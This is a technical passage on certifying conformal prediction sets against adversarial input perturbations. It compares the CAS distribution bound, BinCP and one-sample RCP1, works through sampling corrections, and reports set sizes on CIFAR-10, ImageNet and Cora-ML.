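1. Round each score up to the top of its bin. The rounded score equals the total width of the bins whose lower edge the score exceeds. With edges at every tenth, a score of 0.34 exceeds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so it counts as 0.4. The average score is therefore at most the sum, over all bins, of the bin's width times the probability of exceeding its lower edge.
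2. Whether a score exceeds b_j is a yes-or-no question, and a noisy copy of x gives a yes with probability 1 − F(b_j). The half-space argument limits the probability of a yes around x + δ to g(1 − F(b_j)).
3. Put these limits into the sum from step 1:

s̄(x + δ, y) ≤ Σ_j (b_{j+1} − b_j) · g( 1 − F(b_j) ), with j running from 0 to m − 1.

No better bound is possible from the values F(b_j) alone. The worst-case half-spaces for the different edges are nested, with boundaries perpendicular to δ, so a single step function attains the bound at every edge at once.

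This result comes from *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which predates RSCP and does not address prediction sets. It aims to certify that a classifier's average confidence in a label stays above a chosen value under attack. Its motivating example is a classifier that gives its top label probability 0.55 on every noisy copy of the input. The average then stays at 0.55 however far the input moves, but the mean bound guarantees an average above one half only for perturbations shorter than 0.13σ.

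In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 100,000 noise vectors per image, the distribution bound certified clearly more images than the mean bound, for example at radius 0.25 with σ = 0.25. It also did better in most cases than a mean bound with the best possible confidence limit on the average. So most of the gain comes from using the score's whole distribution, and little from better sampling statistics.

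Both groups write the formula with the first bin counted in full, as if every noisy score exceeded 0. This doesn't loosen the bound when no score is exactly 0, as with APS and HPS in normal use. For a score that is often exactly 0, including the edge at 0 gives a smaller bound that is still valid.

### Three scores with the same mean

Suppose r/σ = 0.5 and three labels each have a smoothed score of 0.5. The first label scores 0 on half of the noisy copies and 1 on the other half. The second has scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the third scores 0.5 on every copy. Under the mean bound, all three smoothed scores can rise to g(0.5) = 0.69.

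| Scores on the noisy copies | Mean bound | Distribution bound, ten bins | Distribution bound, very fine bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on half, 1 on half | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.691 | 0.686 | 0.638 |
| 0.5 on every copy | 0.691 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

For the first label, the probability of exceeding any level below 1 is one half, so every bin contributes its width times 0.691. (The printed formula would give 0.72 with ten bins, which is worse than the mean bound.)

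For the second label, the probabilities of exceeding 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on are 1, 0.9, 0.8, down to 0.1. The function g maps them to 1, 0.963, 0.910, 0.847, 0.774, 0.691, 0.597, 0.490, 0.366 and 0.217, and the bound is their average, 0.686. Rounding to ten bins loses most of the gain. Bins of width w add at most w to the bound, and using a hundred bins lowers it to about 0.643. As the bins narrow, the bound approaches Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.638.

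The third label's score exceeds every level below 0.5 with probability 1 and every level from 0.5 upwards with probability 0. Since g(1) = 1 and g(0) = 0, the perturbation leaves these probabilities unchanged. Gaussian noise reaches every part of the input space with positive probability, so if every noisy copy of x scores 0.5, the score must be 0.5 almost everywhere.

With fine bins, the distribution bound never exceeds the mean bound, because g is concave and so its average over the levels is at most g of the average. The two are equal only when the probability of exceeding a level is the same at all levels, which happens only for scores that are always 0 or 1. With coarse bins, rounding can make the distribution bound larger than the mean bound. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that imposing the mean and distribution constraints together would give a provably tighter bound, but they use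 only the distribution constraint.

Using the distribution bound instead of the mean bound can make a prediction set one or two labels smaller. Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.70, set by an image whose noisy scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1. The mean bound raises the threshold to 0.85, while the distribution bound raises it to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.638 = 0.78. With HPS, a label needs an average probability of 0.22 under the distribution bound instead of 0.15, so at most four labels can enter the set instead of six.

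### Little to gain after PTT

PTT pushes the scores of most noisy copies close to 0 or 1, where the distribution bound is almost the same as the mean bound. If half of the copies score 0.02 and half score 0.98, the distribution bound is 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.691 = 0.684 and the mean bound is 0.691. If 45% of the copies score 0, 45% score 1 and the remaining 10% are spread evenly in between, the two bounds differ by less than 0.001.

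Zargarbashi and colleagues describe PTT as independent of their method and say their bounds could directly improve it. The combination is valid, but these figures suggest the improvement would be small. Both methods reduce the same gap between an ordinary score and the worst case, so once one has removed it, the other has little left to remove.

### Bounding the test scores or the calibration scores

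RSCP can add its allowance to the threshold because the allowance is the same for every image. The distribution bound differs from image to image, so the implementer must choose where to compute it.

One method bounds the test scores. The program calibrates on the clean smoothed scores as usual to get a threshold τ. For a test input x̃, it computes the lowest smoothed score that any image within distance r of x̃ could have for each label, and includes the label in the robust set if this lower limit is at most τ. (The lower limit comes from applying the upper bound to 1 − S.) Since the clean image lies within r of x̃, its score is at least the lower limit, so any label in the ordinary set at the clean image is also in the robust set at x̃.

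The other way is to bound the calibration scores. For each clean calibration example, the program computes an upper limit B(X_i, Y_i) on the smoothed score that its true label could reach within distance r. The threshold τ_B is the ⌈(n+1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these limits, and the set at x̃ contains every label with s̄(x̃, y) ≤ τ_B. The proof has two lines:

- B is a fixed function of an image and its label, so the limits for the n calibration examples and the clean test example are exchangeable. Hence B(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) ≤ τ_B with probability at least 1 − α.
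- Whatever the adversary does within distance r, s̄(X̃_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) ≤ B(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}).

The program never computes B for the test image. The argument needs only its rank among the calibration limits.

With the mean bound, bounding the test scores and bounding the calibration scores return identical sets. B equals g(s̄) and g is increasing, so the quantile of the limits is g(τ), and s̄(x̃, y) ≤ g(τ) is equivalent to g⁻¹(s̄(x̃, y)) ≤ τ. With the distribution bound, the sets can differ. Suppose r/σ = 0.5, τ = 0.62, and two labels each have a smoothed score of 0.75 at x̃. The first scores 0.75 on every noisy copy, so its lower limit is 0.75 and bounding the test scores excludes it. The second scores 1 on three quarters of the copies and 0 on the rest, so its lower limit is 0.57 and bounding the test scores includes it. Bounding the calibration scores gives both labels the same answer,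 because it uses only each label's average score at x̃. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zargarbashi and colleagues, CAS produced smaller sets with bounded calibration scores than with bounded test scores, while RSCP's sets were comparable either way.

Bounding the calibration scores also takes fewer calculations, one bound per calibration example instead of one per label of every test image. The authors timed both versions on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noise vectors:

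| Stage | Bounding test scores | Bounding calibration scores |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, 204 images | 0.15 s | 0.79 s |
| Testing, 100 images | 2.93 s | 0.15 s |
| Total | 3.08 s | 0.94 s |

The first version computes 1,000 bounds and the second computes 204. On ImageNet, the first version computes 1,000 bounds for each test image, and the second computes none after calibration.

These times almost certainly exclude running the network. At the speed Gendler and colleagues reported in 2022, 0.03 seconds for 256 noisy copies of one image, evaluating the 3.04 million copies of the 304 images would take about six minutes. The two seconds saved are small compared with the time smoothing takes, so the effect on set size is a stronger reason to bound the calibration scores.

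### The sampling correction

The distribution F is as unknown as the smoothed score. The program sees only the empirical distribution F_N, where F_N(t) is the share of the N sampled scores that are at most t. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the error for all t at once. With probability at least 1 − β,

| F_N(t) − F(t) | ≤ ε for every t, where ε = √( ln(2/β) / 2N ).

Apart from the 2 inside the logarithm, this is Hoeffding's half-width for the mean alone, so bounding the whole curve widens the interval only slightly. Because the inequality holds for every t simultaneously, adding bins does not increase the failure probability, and the program may even choose the bin edges after the scores are sampled. Kumar and colleagues chose edges that put equal numbers of sampled scores in each bin.

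CAS with correction splits its total failure budget η equally between the calibration examples and the K labels of the test image.

1. For each calibration example, compute F_N from the noisy scores of the true label, with failure probability η/(2n). Subtract the corresponding ε from F_N at every edge, replacing negative values by 0, and put the result into the distribution bound.
2. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1 − α + η)⌉-th smallest of the corrected bounds as the threshold.
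3. For a test input x̃, subtract from each Monte Carlo score ŝ(x̃, y) an empirical Bernstein allowance with failure probability η/(2K). Return the label if the result is at most the threshold.

The true label's bound exceeds its exact quantile with probability at most α − η. The probability that any calibration bound fails is at most η/2, and so is the probability that the test allowance fails. These three probabilities sum to at most α.

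Lowering the distribution function by ε treats the lowest-scoring share ε of the noisy copies as if they had scored 1. With 150 calibration images, 10,000 noise vectors and η = 0.002, ε is 0.025, so the program sets the lowest 2.5% of the scores to 1. With 2,000 noise vectors the share is 5.6%, and with 256 it is 15.7%.

The loss is worst for scores concentrated at one end of the scale. If a label scores 0 on all 10,000 copies, the DKW correction treats 2.5% of them as 1, and a perturbation with r/σ = 0.5 could raise that share to 7.2%. The mean bound is much tighter here because Bernstein's inequality uses the zero variance. Its allowance is 0.003, which the perturbation raises to 0.012. For scores spread evenly over the range, the DKW correction adds only about 0.024 to the limit of 0.638, and the distribution bound remains tighter than the mean bound.

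This is why the correction works better for CAS at calibration than at test time. A test image has many implausible labels, and their scores are near 1 on every noisy copy. Suppose there are ten labels, η = 0.002, 10,000 noise vectors and a threshold τ of 0.92 before any correction. When the program bounds the test scores, the DKW correction lowers the bound to 0.93 for a label that scores 1 on every copy. The extra Hoeffding allowance for the unseen clean score, about 0.02 as in RSCP+, brings the bound below 0.92, so every label enters the set.

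When the program bounds the calibration scores, it applies DKW only to true labels. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the noisy scores of these labels as often more spread out. If the image that sets the threshold has scores spread evenly between 0.84 and 1, its corrected bound is about 0.95. The implausible label gets only the Bernstein allowance, which leaves it at 0.998, so it stays out of the prediction set. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that CAS benefits considerably from correcting at calibration.

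### Which confidence bounds have to hold

As with RSCP+, coverage depends only on the true label's allowance, so step 3 need not divide half the budget among the K labels. Each label's allowance only needs to hold with probability 1 − η/2, and the published proof uses the inequality only for the true label. The division would matter for a stronger guarantee, such as a high probability that the set contains every label that exact smoothed scores would admit.

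The failure probability η also need not be divided among the calibration examples, by the same argument that would let RSCP+ calibrate on upper confidence limits. The corrected bounds are exchangeable scores, so only the bound that the clean test image would have received and the test allowance have to be valid, and each can have failure probability η/2. With 10,000 noise vectors and η = 0.002, this reduces ε from 0.025 to 0.019 for 150 calibration images and from 0.029 to 0.019 for 10,000.

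These savings matter most on data sets with many classes. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* reports that corrected CAS with 2,000 noise vectors returned all 1,000 ImageNet labels at a 90% target, probably because of the union bound over the large number of classes. The paper therefore compares methods at 85%.

The arithmetic only partly supports that explanation. With η = 0.002, the Bernstein allowance for a label with no variance is 0.017 when the program divides the budget among 1,000 labels, and 0.009 when it does not. A label that scores 1 on every copy therefore enters the prediction set once the threshold passes 0.983 with the division, or 0.991 without it. Dropping the division would keep such labels out only if the threshold lay between these two values.

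The more basic problem is that HPS scores on ImageNet cluster near 1. A true label with an average probability of 0.01 has a score of 0.99, although it is ten times as probable as the average label, and an additive allowance of 0.01 erases that difference. The DKW step makes this worse. With 2,000 noise vectors and 150 calibration images, it gives a corrected bound of almost 1 to any true label that scores low on fewer than 5.6% of its noisy copies.

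### Evasion experiments

Zargarbashi and colleagues compared CAS with RSCP on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the graph data set Cora-ML. For the images, they used the noise-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues, with σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet. They computed each smoothed score from 10,000 noise vectors and averaged the results over 100 random calibration sets. Each set had only 100 to 150 examples, because they consider a thousand spare labelled examples unrealistic. At that size, coverage varies between calibration sets by about 2.5 percentage points around a 90% target.

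The main comparison used no sampling correction. Coverage on clean CIFAR-10 images grew with the radius for both methods, but more slowly for CAS. CAS also gave smaller sets at every radius and target coverage on all three data sets. This advantage grew with the radius, and the authors describe it as a factor of two or even three at the larger radii, especially on ImageNet and Cora-ML. CAS did better with both HPS and APS, and it returned more sets containing only the true label.

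The authors also measured the largest radius at which the robust sets are on average no bigger than ordinary conformal sets. This radius was always larger for CAS than for RSCP. With less noise, both methods gave smaller sets at small radii, but the sets grew faster with the radius.

The corrected comparison covered only CIFAR-10, and each method used whichever correction suited it, at calibration or at test time. At the large radii where RSCP's sets held almost every label, CAS kept a low average set size, and its set sizes varied less from one test image to the next. The correction still makes the sets considerably larger. Exact figures are available for a variant of CAS that also covers corrupted calibration data. When the adversary may alter every calibration image, this variant computes its threshold from the same worst-case bounds as calibration-time CAS. Its sets on CIFAR-10 averaged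 2.47 labels at r = 0.12 and 4.48 at r = 0.25 without correction, and 3.17 and 7.32 with it. That correction includes a Hoeffding allowance that the evasion setting does not need, so the increase should be somewhat smaller against evasion alone.

For ImageNet and Cora-ML, the 2024 paper reports only uncorrected results, whose guarantee is asymptotic. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* reports corrected results, which are much less favourable. On CIFAR-10, the correction markedly enlarged CAS's sets once the number of noise vectors fell below 2,000. On ImageNet, CAS's sets were about as small as the newer method's without the correction, but much larger with it. The factor of two or three on ImageNet therefore measures how much tighter the distribution bound is when the distribution is known exactly. With 2,000 noise vectors, a user who needs a finite-sample guarantee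 loses most of that advantage.

### Sparse binary data

Gaussian noise makes little sense for inputs made of zeros and ones. In Cora-ML, each input is a scientific paper in a citation network, and its features record which words the paper contains. It is natural to measure an attack by the number of features it flips, so the adversary may turn at most r_a zeros into ones and at most r_d ones into zeros. Bojchevski and colleagues (2020) smooth such data by flipping each feature at random, with different probabilities for zeros and ones. Zargarbashi and colleagues add a missing word with probability 0.01 and delete a present word with probability 0.6. If the probability of adding a word were also large, the noise would fill a nearly empty list with random words.

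The worst-case problem is the same as before, but r_a + r_d + 1 regions replace the half-spaces. Within a region, every noisy input has the same ratio of its probability under the perturbed input to its probability under the clean one. To maximise the average of h around the perturbed input, the algorithm sets h to 1 in the region with the highest ratio, then in the next highest, and so on until the average around the clean input reaches p.

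Suppose the adversary deletes a single word. The noise removes this word from 60% of the copies of the clean input. The perturbed input already lacks the word, so 99% of its noisy copies lack it too. For a 0/1 score with mean 0.5 on the clean copies, the worst h equals 1 on five sixths of the copies without the word and 0 on all others. Its average over the perturbed copies is 5/6 × 0.99 = 0.825.

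Zargarbashi and colleagues extended the calculation to the whole distribution. The edges do not interact, so the algorithm solves one small filling problem per edge and takes a few milliseconds in total. In the same example, a score spread evenly between 0 and 1 gets a bound of 0.695 with very fine bins, and a constant score of 0.5 gets a bound of 0.5. The bound from the mean alone is 0.825 for all three scores, so the distribution can matter even more here than under Gaussian noise.

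Discrete attacks are not symmetric, so it matters whether a program bounds the test scores or the calibration scores. If the adversary deleted two words, the clean input is two additions away from the observed one. A program that bounds the test scores must therefore swap r_a and r_d, while one that bounds the calibration scores starts from the clean input and uses them unchanged.

The Cora-ML results show that the distribution bound is tighter than the mean bound on such data, but they are weak evidence about protecting real graphs. In the experiments, the model is trained and calibrated with the entire clean graph available, and the adversary alters the graph afterwards. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* uses the same setting and cites Gosch and colleagues (2023), who show that a model can achieve perfect robustness in it by memorising the clean graph. In practice,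 new nodes arrive after training, and an adversary can alter them before the defender has seen a clean version.

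## Turning each noisy score into a yes or no

CAS corrects for sampling error by adding allowances on the score scale. When most scores are close to 1, as on ImageNet, these allowances can obscure the differences between labels. BinCP (binarized conformal prediction), from *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, sets a cut-off t, checks whether each noisy copy of an image scores at most t, and uses only the share of copies that pass, rather than an average of the scores.

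Write P_t(x, y) for the pass probability of label y at input x:

P_t(x, y) = P( S(x + v, y) ≤ t ).

A label enters the prediction set if its pass probability is at least p. With HPS, t = 0.62 and p = 0.60, the classifier must give the label a probability of at least 0.38 on at least 60% of the noisy copies.

### Calibrating a pair of numbers

Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1 − α)⌉, the rank that sets the threshold in ordinary conformal prediction. BinCP needs a pair (t, p) such that the true labels of at least k calibration examples have pass probability p or more at cut-off t. Many pairs satisfy this, but searching all of them for the smallest prediction sets would lose the guarantee, because it would fit both numbers to the calibration examples and the rank argument covers only one. BinCP therefore fixes either t or p in advance and calibrates the other.

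- **Fixed probability.** For each calibration example, find the lowest cut-off at which its true label passes on a share p of the noisy copies. This is the p-quantile of its noisy scores. The k-th smallest of these cut-offs is t.
- **Fixed cut-off.** For each calibration example, compute the pass probability of its true label at t. The k-th largest of these probabilities is p.

Each version is ordinary conformal prediction with a new score. In the first the score is the p-quantile of the noisy scores, and in the second it is 1 − P_t. The usual theorem therefore gives

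P( P_t(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) ≥ p ) ≥ 1 − α

for a clean test image. If the noisy scores have continuous, strictly increasing distribution functions, the two versions agree: calibrating t for a fixed p, and then calibrating p for that t, leads back to the same p.

The fixed cut-off is riskier in practice, because if t is so low that more than a share α of the true labels never pass, the calibrated p is 0 and every label enters the prediction set. The fixed-probability version adjusts t to the data. The main experiments used it with p = 0.6 on images, where small changes in p made no difference to the results.

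### Lowering the requirement once

The pass probability is the average of a yes-or-no function under Gaussian noise, so the bound that Cohen and colleagues proved for classifiers applies to it directly. If an adversary moves x to x̃, at most r away, then

P_t(x̃, y) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹( P_t(x, y) ) − r/σ ).

A certificate is a proven limit of this kind. BinCP applies it once, to p, and returns every label whose pass probability at the test input is at least

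p_r = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

For p = 0.60 and r/σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.60) ≈ 0.25, and Φ(0.25 − 0.5) ≈ 0.40. The proof of robust coverage is short:

- With probability at least 1 − α, the true label of the clean test image has P_t(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) ≥ p.
- Whenever this happens, P_t(X̃_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ) = p_r, because the right-hand side of the certificate rises with the pass probability.

The cut-off t depends on the calibration data, but the certificate holds for every t, so this does no harm.

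Suppose the nine calibration images in the earlier example have 0.6-quantiles of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.27, 0.40, 0.62 and 0.91. At an 80% target, t is 0.62. On any one noisy copy, at most two labels can have a probability of at least 0.38, the probability needed to pass, so the pass probabilities of all labels add up to at most 2. At most three labels can therefore reach 60%, and at most four can reach the lowered requirement of 40%.

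For a fixed cut-off t, this procedure is RSCP with a base score that equals 0 when S ≤ t and 1 otherwise. Using the distribution bound of CAS would not tighten the result, because it equals the mean bound when scores are always 0 or 1. PTT approaches the same construction as its sigmoid turns into a step. Unlike PTT, BinCP can choose the position of the step from the calibration set, so it needs no separate holdout images.

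Using a single certificate is less novel than the paper's title suggests. CAS computes at least one bound for every calibration or test point, but exact RSCP also inflates just one threshold, and the time saved is small compared with the time spent running the network. The more useful consequence of turning scores into yes or no is that any existing certificate for yes-or-no classifiers can replace the Gaussian one.

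### The symmetry of the noise

One certificate can work for all images only if it depends on the pass probability and not on the image. Gaussian noise makes this possible because moving an image shifts its cloud of noisy copies without changing the cloud's shape, and the cloud looks the same in every direction. The worst case for any image and any perturbation of length r is therefore the same as for an image at the origin moved a distance r along one axis.

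*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* also requires the upper and lower bounds to be inverses, so that raising a pass probability as far as a perturbation can, then lowering the result as far as a perturbation can, returns the original value. Gaussian noise meets this condition because the two steps add and subtract r/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale. The condition implies that bounding the test scores, bounding the calibration scores and lowering p once all give identical sets. The coverage proof above does not use it, so a method that fails the condition would still be valid, though its sets could differ from those obtained by bounding the test scores. According to *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, the condition holds whenever the clean and perturbed points can be swapped in the worst-case problem.

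The paper proves the symmetry for two other kinds of noise. For uniform noise on an interval of width 2λ, with perturbations measured by the sum of absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), the certificate subtracts r/(2λ) from p. If r/(2λ) is 0.2, a p of 0.60 becomes 0.40.

For the random bit flips used on Cora-ML, the upper bound undoes the lower bound if the numbers of additions and deletions are swapped. Suppose again that the adversary deletes one word, which the noise would have removed from 60% of the copies anyway. The word is missing from 99% of the noisy copies of the perturbed input. A pass probability of 0.90 falls the most if all copies with the word pass (40% of the clean copies, 1% of the perturbed ones), along with five sixths of the copies without it. The perturbed pass probability is then 0.01 + 0.825 = 0.835. In the other direction, the highest clean pass probability compatible with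 0.835 is 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90. The same deletion can cut a pass probability of 0.60 to 0.34, which explains why the experiments used p = 0.9 on this data set.

### The binomial correction

A program can only count how many of N noisy copies pass. This count follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson interval gives exact confidence limits for the pass probability. If M of N copies pass, the lower limit is the pass probability at which M or more passes would occur with probability β, and the upper limit is the one at which M or fewer would. Each limit is wrong with probability at most β, whatever the true pass probability.

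With a total failure budget of η, the fixed-probability version runs as follows.

1. For each calibration example, draw N noise vectors and take the ⌈pN⌉-th smallest score of the true label.
2. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1 − α + η)⌉-th smallest of these n numbers as t.
3. Compute the lower limit p↓ for ⌈pN⌉ passes out of N, and lower it to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p↓) − r/σ ).
4. For the test input, draw N fresh noise vectors, count the passes of each label, and return the label if its upper limit is at least the number from step 3.

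The published method gives each bound a failure probability of η/(n + K), where K is the number of classes. As with RSCP+ and CAS, dividing η this way is unnecessary. If the clean test image were scored with fresh noise, its ⌈pN⌉-th smallest score would be at most t with probability at least 1 − α + η. For continuous scores, the exact pass probability with that score as the threshold follows a beta distribution, and p↓ is its β-quantile. So only two limits have to hold, p↓ and the upper limit for the true label at the perturbed image, and each can have failure probability η/2.

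For p = 0.60, N = 150, β = 0.001 and r/σ = 0.5, the lower limit for 90 passes out of 150 is 0.47, and the certificate reduces it to 0.28. A label then enters the set if at least 26 of its 150 noisy copies (17%) pass. The required share rises to about 34% with 2,000 noise vectors and to 40% with exact probabilities. The correction therefore still lowers the required share a good deal at 150 samples, but it doesn't make the sets trivial.

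### Why fewer samples suffice

The binomial interval improves most on Hoeffding's bound when the share of passing samples is near 0 or 1. With 150 samples and β = 0.001, its error at a share of 0.60 is 0.13, only slightly less than Hoeffding's 0.15. For a label that never passes, its upper limit is 0.045, while Hoeffding's is 0.15. Most wrong labels pass rarely, so the binomial correction can keep them out of the prediction set.

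In the fixed-probability version, the calibration scores do not affect the sampling allowance. A label that never passes enters only if the lowered requirement drops to its upper limit, and both numbers depend solely on p, N, β and r/σ. The user can compute the point at which this happens before collecting any data:

| Noise vectors N | Lower limit for p = 0.60 | Upper limit for a label that never passes | Every label enters once r/σ passes |
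|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 0.47 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 0.027 | 1.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.003 | 2.9 |

RSCP+ returns every label above a certain calibration threshold. BinCP has no equivalent threshold, but its sets can still be large if the classifier is poor, because t then rises until many labels pass.

The paper supports its choice of interval with simulations. For scores drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and cut-offs of 0.6 or more, the Clopper–Pearson error with 100 samples was below the Bernstein error with 250. For scores from a bell-shaped beta distribution, Hoeffding's bound was the tighter of the two less than 25% of the time, even in the worst setting. These comparisons are only indirect evidence, because the Clopper–Pearson interval is for a pass probability and the others are for an average score, so an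 error of 0.05 does not have the same effect on set size for both.

### Scores without limits

RSCP and CAS require scores between 0 and 1, because their proofs compare the score with functions in that range and their sampling bounds don't hold without it. BinCP records only whether S is at most t, as a 0 or 1, so S can be any real number, including a logit, the raw output a network produces before converting it to a probability.

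The freedom to use other scores has not yet led to smaller sets. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, HPS gave smaller sets than logits or APS at every radius.

Applying a strictly increasing function to the score transforms every quantile by that same function, so the fixed-probability version returns the same sets. Scores of 0.990 and 0.999 are as easy to tell apart as 0.1 and 0.9, provided that their order is stable under noise. On ImageNet, where HPS scores cluster near 1, this probably helps BinCP more than its handling of the many classes does. With 2,000 noise vectors, even dividing a budget of 0.002 among 1,200 bounds would lower the requirement at r/σ = 0.5 only from 0.37 to 0.35.

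### Set sizes on CIFAR-10

The experiments used Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained networks, with 2,000 noise vectors per image and calibration sets of 100 to 250 examples. Each result is an average over 100 random calibration sets. The table gives average set sizes on CIFAR-10 with HPS, with sampling corrections included for both methods.

| σ | r | CAS, 90% target | BinCP, 90% target | CAS, 95% target | BinCP, 95% target |
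|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.84 | 1.67 | 6.73 | 2.39 |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 7.08 | 2.37 | 10.00 | 3.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 4.08 | 2.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 6.75 | 3.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 | 9.95 | 4.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.27 | 2.84 | 4.85 | 3.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.22 | 3.52 | 6.44 | 4.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 9.29 | 5.32 |

BinCP's sets were smaller in every row. At a 90% target and r/σ near 0.5, the ratio that Gendler and colleagues recommended, they were only 11% to 13% smaller. The largest differences come from rows where r/σ is about 2 and CAS barely works, which a CAS user would avoid by choosing more noise. If each method gets the best of the three noise scales at each radius, BinCP's sets are 9% smaller at r = 0.12, 15% at r = 0.25, 17% at r = 0.5 and 25% at r = 0.75. At a 95% target, the same comparison gives sets 30% to 43% smaller,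 presumably because the higher target pushes the CAS threshold towards 1, where additive allowances do the most harm.

The results with APS look similar. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, the sets averaged 2.90 labels for CAS and 2.54 for BinCP. Both methods returned all ten labels whenever r/σ was 3 or more, which is consistent with the calculated limit of 2.9 for BinCP.

BinCP also tolerates a mismatch between training and smoothing noise. For a network trained at σ = 0.12 and smoothed at σ = 0.25, CAS returned all ten labels at every radius, while BinCP returned 4.9 on average at r = 0.06. Matching the noise scales is still far better, since BinCP returned 1.8 labels on average in the same setting when the network was trained at σ = 0.25.

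### ImageNet, graphs and exact certificates

On ImageNet at the 90% target, BinCP gave useful sets, while corrected CAS returned every label. Without the correction, the two methods gave sets of about the same size. The correction did not make BinCP's sets much larger, so its advantage comes almost entirely from losing less to the correction. With more noise vectors, CAS catches up with BinCP.

BinCP also gave smaller sets than CAS on the citation graph Cora-ML, where extra noise vectors helped CAS considerably but BinCP hardly at all. The caveat about CAS applies here too, because the defender sees the whole clean graph during training.

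For perturbations measured by the ℓ1 norm, BinCP can avoid sampling error. Levine and Feizi (2021) designed a smoothing noise that takes only finitely many values, so BinCP can run the network on all of them and compute the pass probability exactly. On CIFAR-10 this noise gave clearly smaller sets than Gaussian noise at every radius. The Gaussian sets are also valid for the ℓ1 norm, since a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, but they also protect against some perturbations whose ℓ1 norm exceeds the radius.

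### Against RSCP+ with the reshaped score

On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25 and 2,000 noise vectors, BinCP gave smaller sets than RSCP+ with PTT. However, the test put PTT at a disadvantage by allowing only about 380 labelled images, 200 of them for the ranking step, whereas Yan and colleagues had used thousands. With 200 images, the estimated 90th percentile of the scores has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, while the sigmoid, with T = 0.001, makes most of its rise within less than one. The small number of images and the low T both make PTT more dependent on the holdout set.

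In the same experiment, BinCP produced slightly smaller sets at larger radii with the PTT score than with HPS. PTT applies an increasing function, which preserves the order of the scores, so this reshaping cannot explain the difference if BinCP used a fixed probability. In that case, the difference must come from ties in the ranks, the small random numbers added to break them, or chance in the data splits.

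### Later tests

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, from the same research group, reran BinCP on CIFAR-10 with between 30 and 200 noise vectors and about 205 calibration images. It reported BinCP's set sizes as differences from another method's, so the table below adds the other method's sizes back. The target is 90% coverage, with σ = 0.5. The last row comes from the original experiments, which used different calibration draws.

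| Noise vectors N | r = 0.12 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| 150 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 2,000 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The original paper highlights 150 samples as enough for small sets on CIFAR-10. Sets at 150 samples are usable, but about a third larger than at 2,000. With 60 samples, BinCP still failed at r = 0.5, where r/σ is 1. The calculation behind the earlier table puts the limit on r/σ for 60 samples just below 1. With β = 0.001, the same calculation would allow small radii at 30 samples. The published method divides its budget among about 215 bounds, which makes the limits stricter and would explain why it returned every label even at r = 0.06.

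*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* applies the binary certificate to a different task, deciding whether an adversary could have changed a classifier's top label. It replaces full randomized smoothing with a quick check, such as whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a cut-off. Calibration sets the cut-off so that the check approves a changed prediction on at most a share α of inputs. In one version, the program counts how often the check errs on noisy copies of each calibration input, takes the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate and raises it using the Gaussian bound. In the main ImageNet test, with α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the calibrated check approved 56% of the images with one network run each, while full smoothing certified 70% with 1,950 runs each. Both run counts leave out the 50 runs that choose the label. The quick check limits errors only on average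 over inputs.

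## Certifying the procedure with one noise sample

BinCP needs many noisy copies of each image because it estimates a pass probability for every label. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, NeurIPS 2025) introduces RCP1 (robust conformal prediction with one sample), which avoids this estimate by applying the Gaussian bound to the probability that the prediction set contains the true label.

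The algorithm is split conformal prediction on noisy images, with a higher rank for the threshold.

1. For each calibration example, draw one noise vector v_i and compute S(X_i + v_i, Y_i).
2. Replace the target coverage 1 − α with the raised level 1 − α′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ ).
3. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1 − α′)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold t.
4. For a test input x̃, draw one fresh noise vector v and return every label y with S(x̃ + v, y) ≤ t.

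The network runs once per image, because all labels share the same noisy copy. The score can be any real number, as in BinCP.

Suppose the nine scores from the earlier example, with 0.62 and 0.91 as the two largest, each come from a single noisy copy. At an 80% target and r/σ = 0.25, the raised level is 86%. The threshold moves from the eighth score, 0.62, to the ninth, 0.91, so a label is included if its probability is at least 0.09. At r/σ = 0.5, the raised level is 91%, which would require a tenth score, so the procedure returns every label.

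### Why average coverage survives an attack

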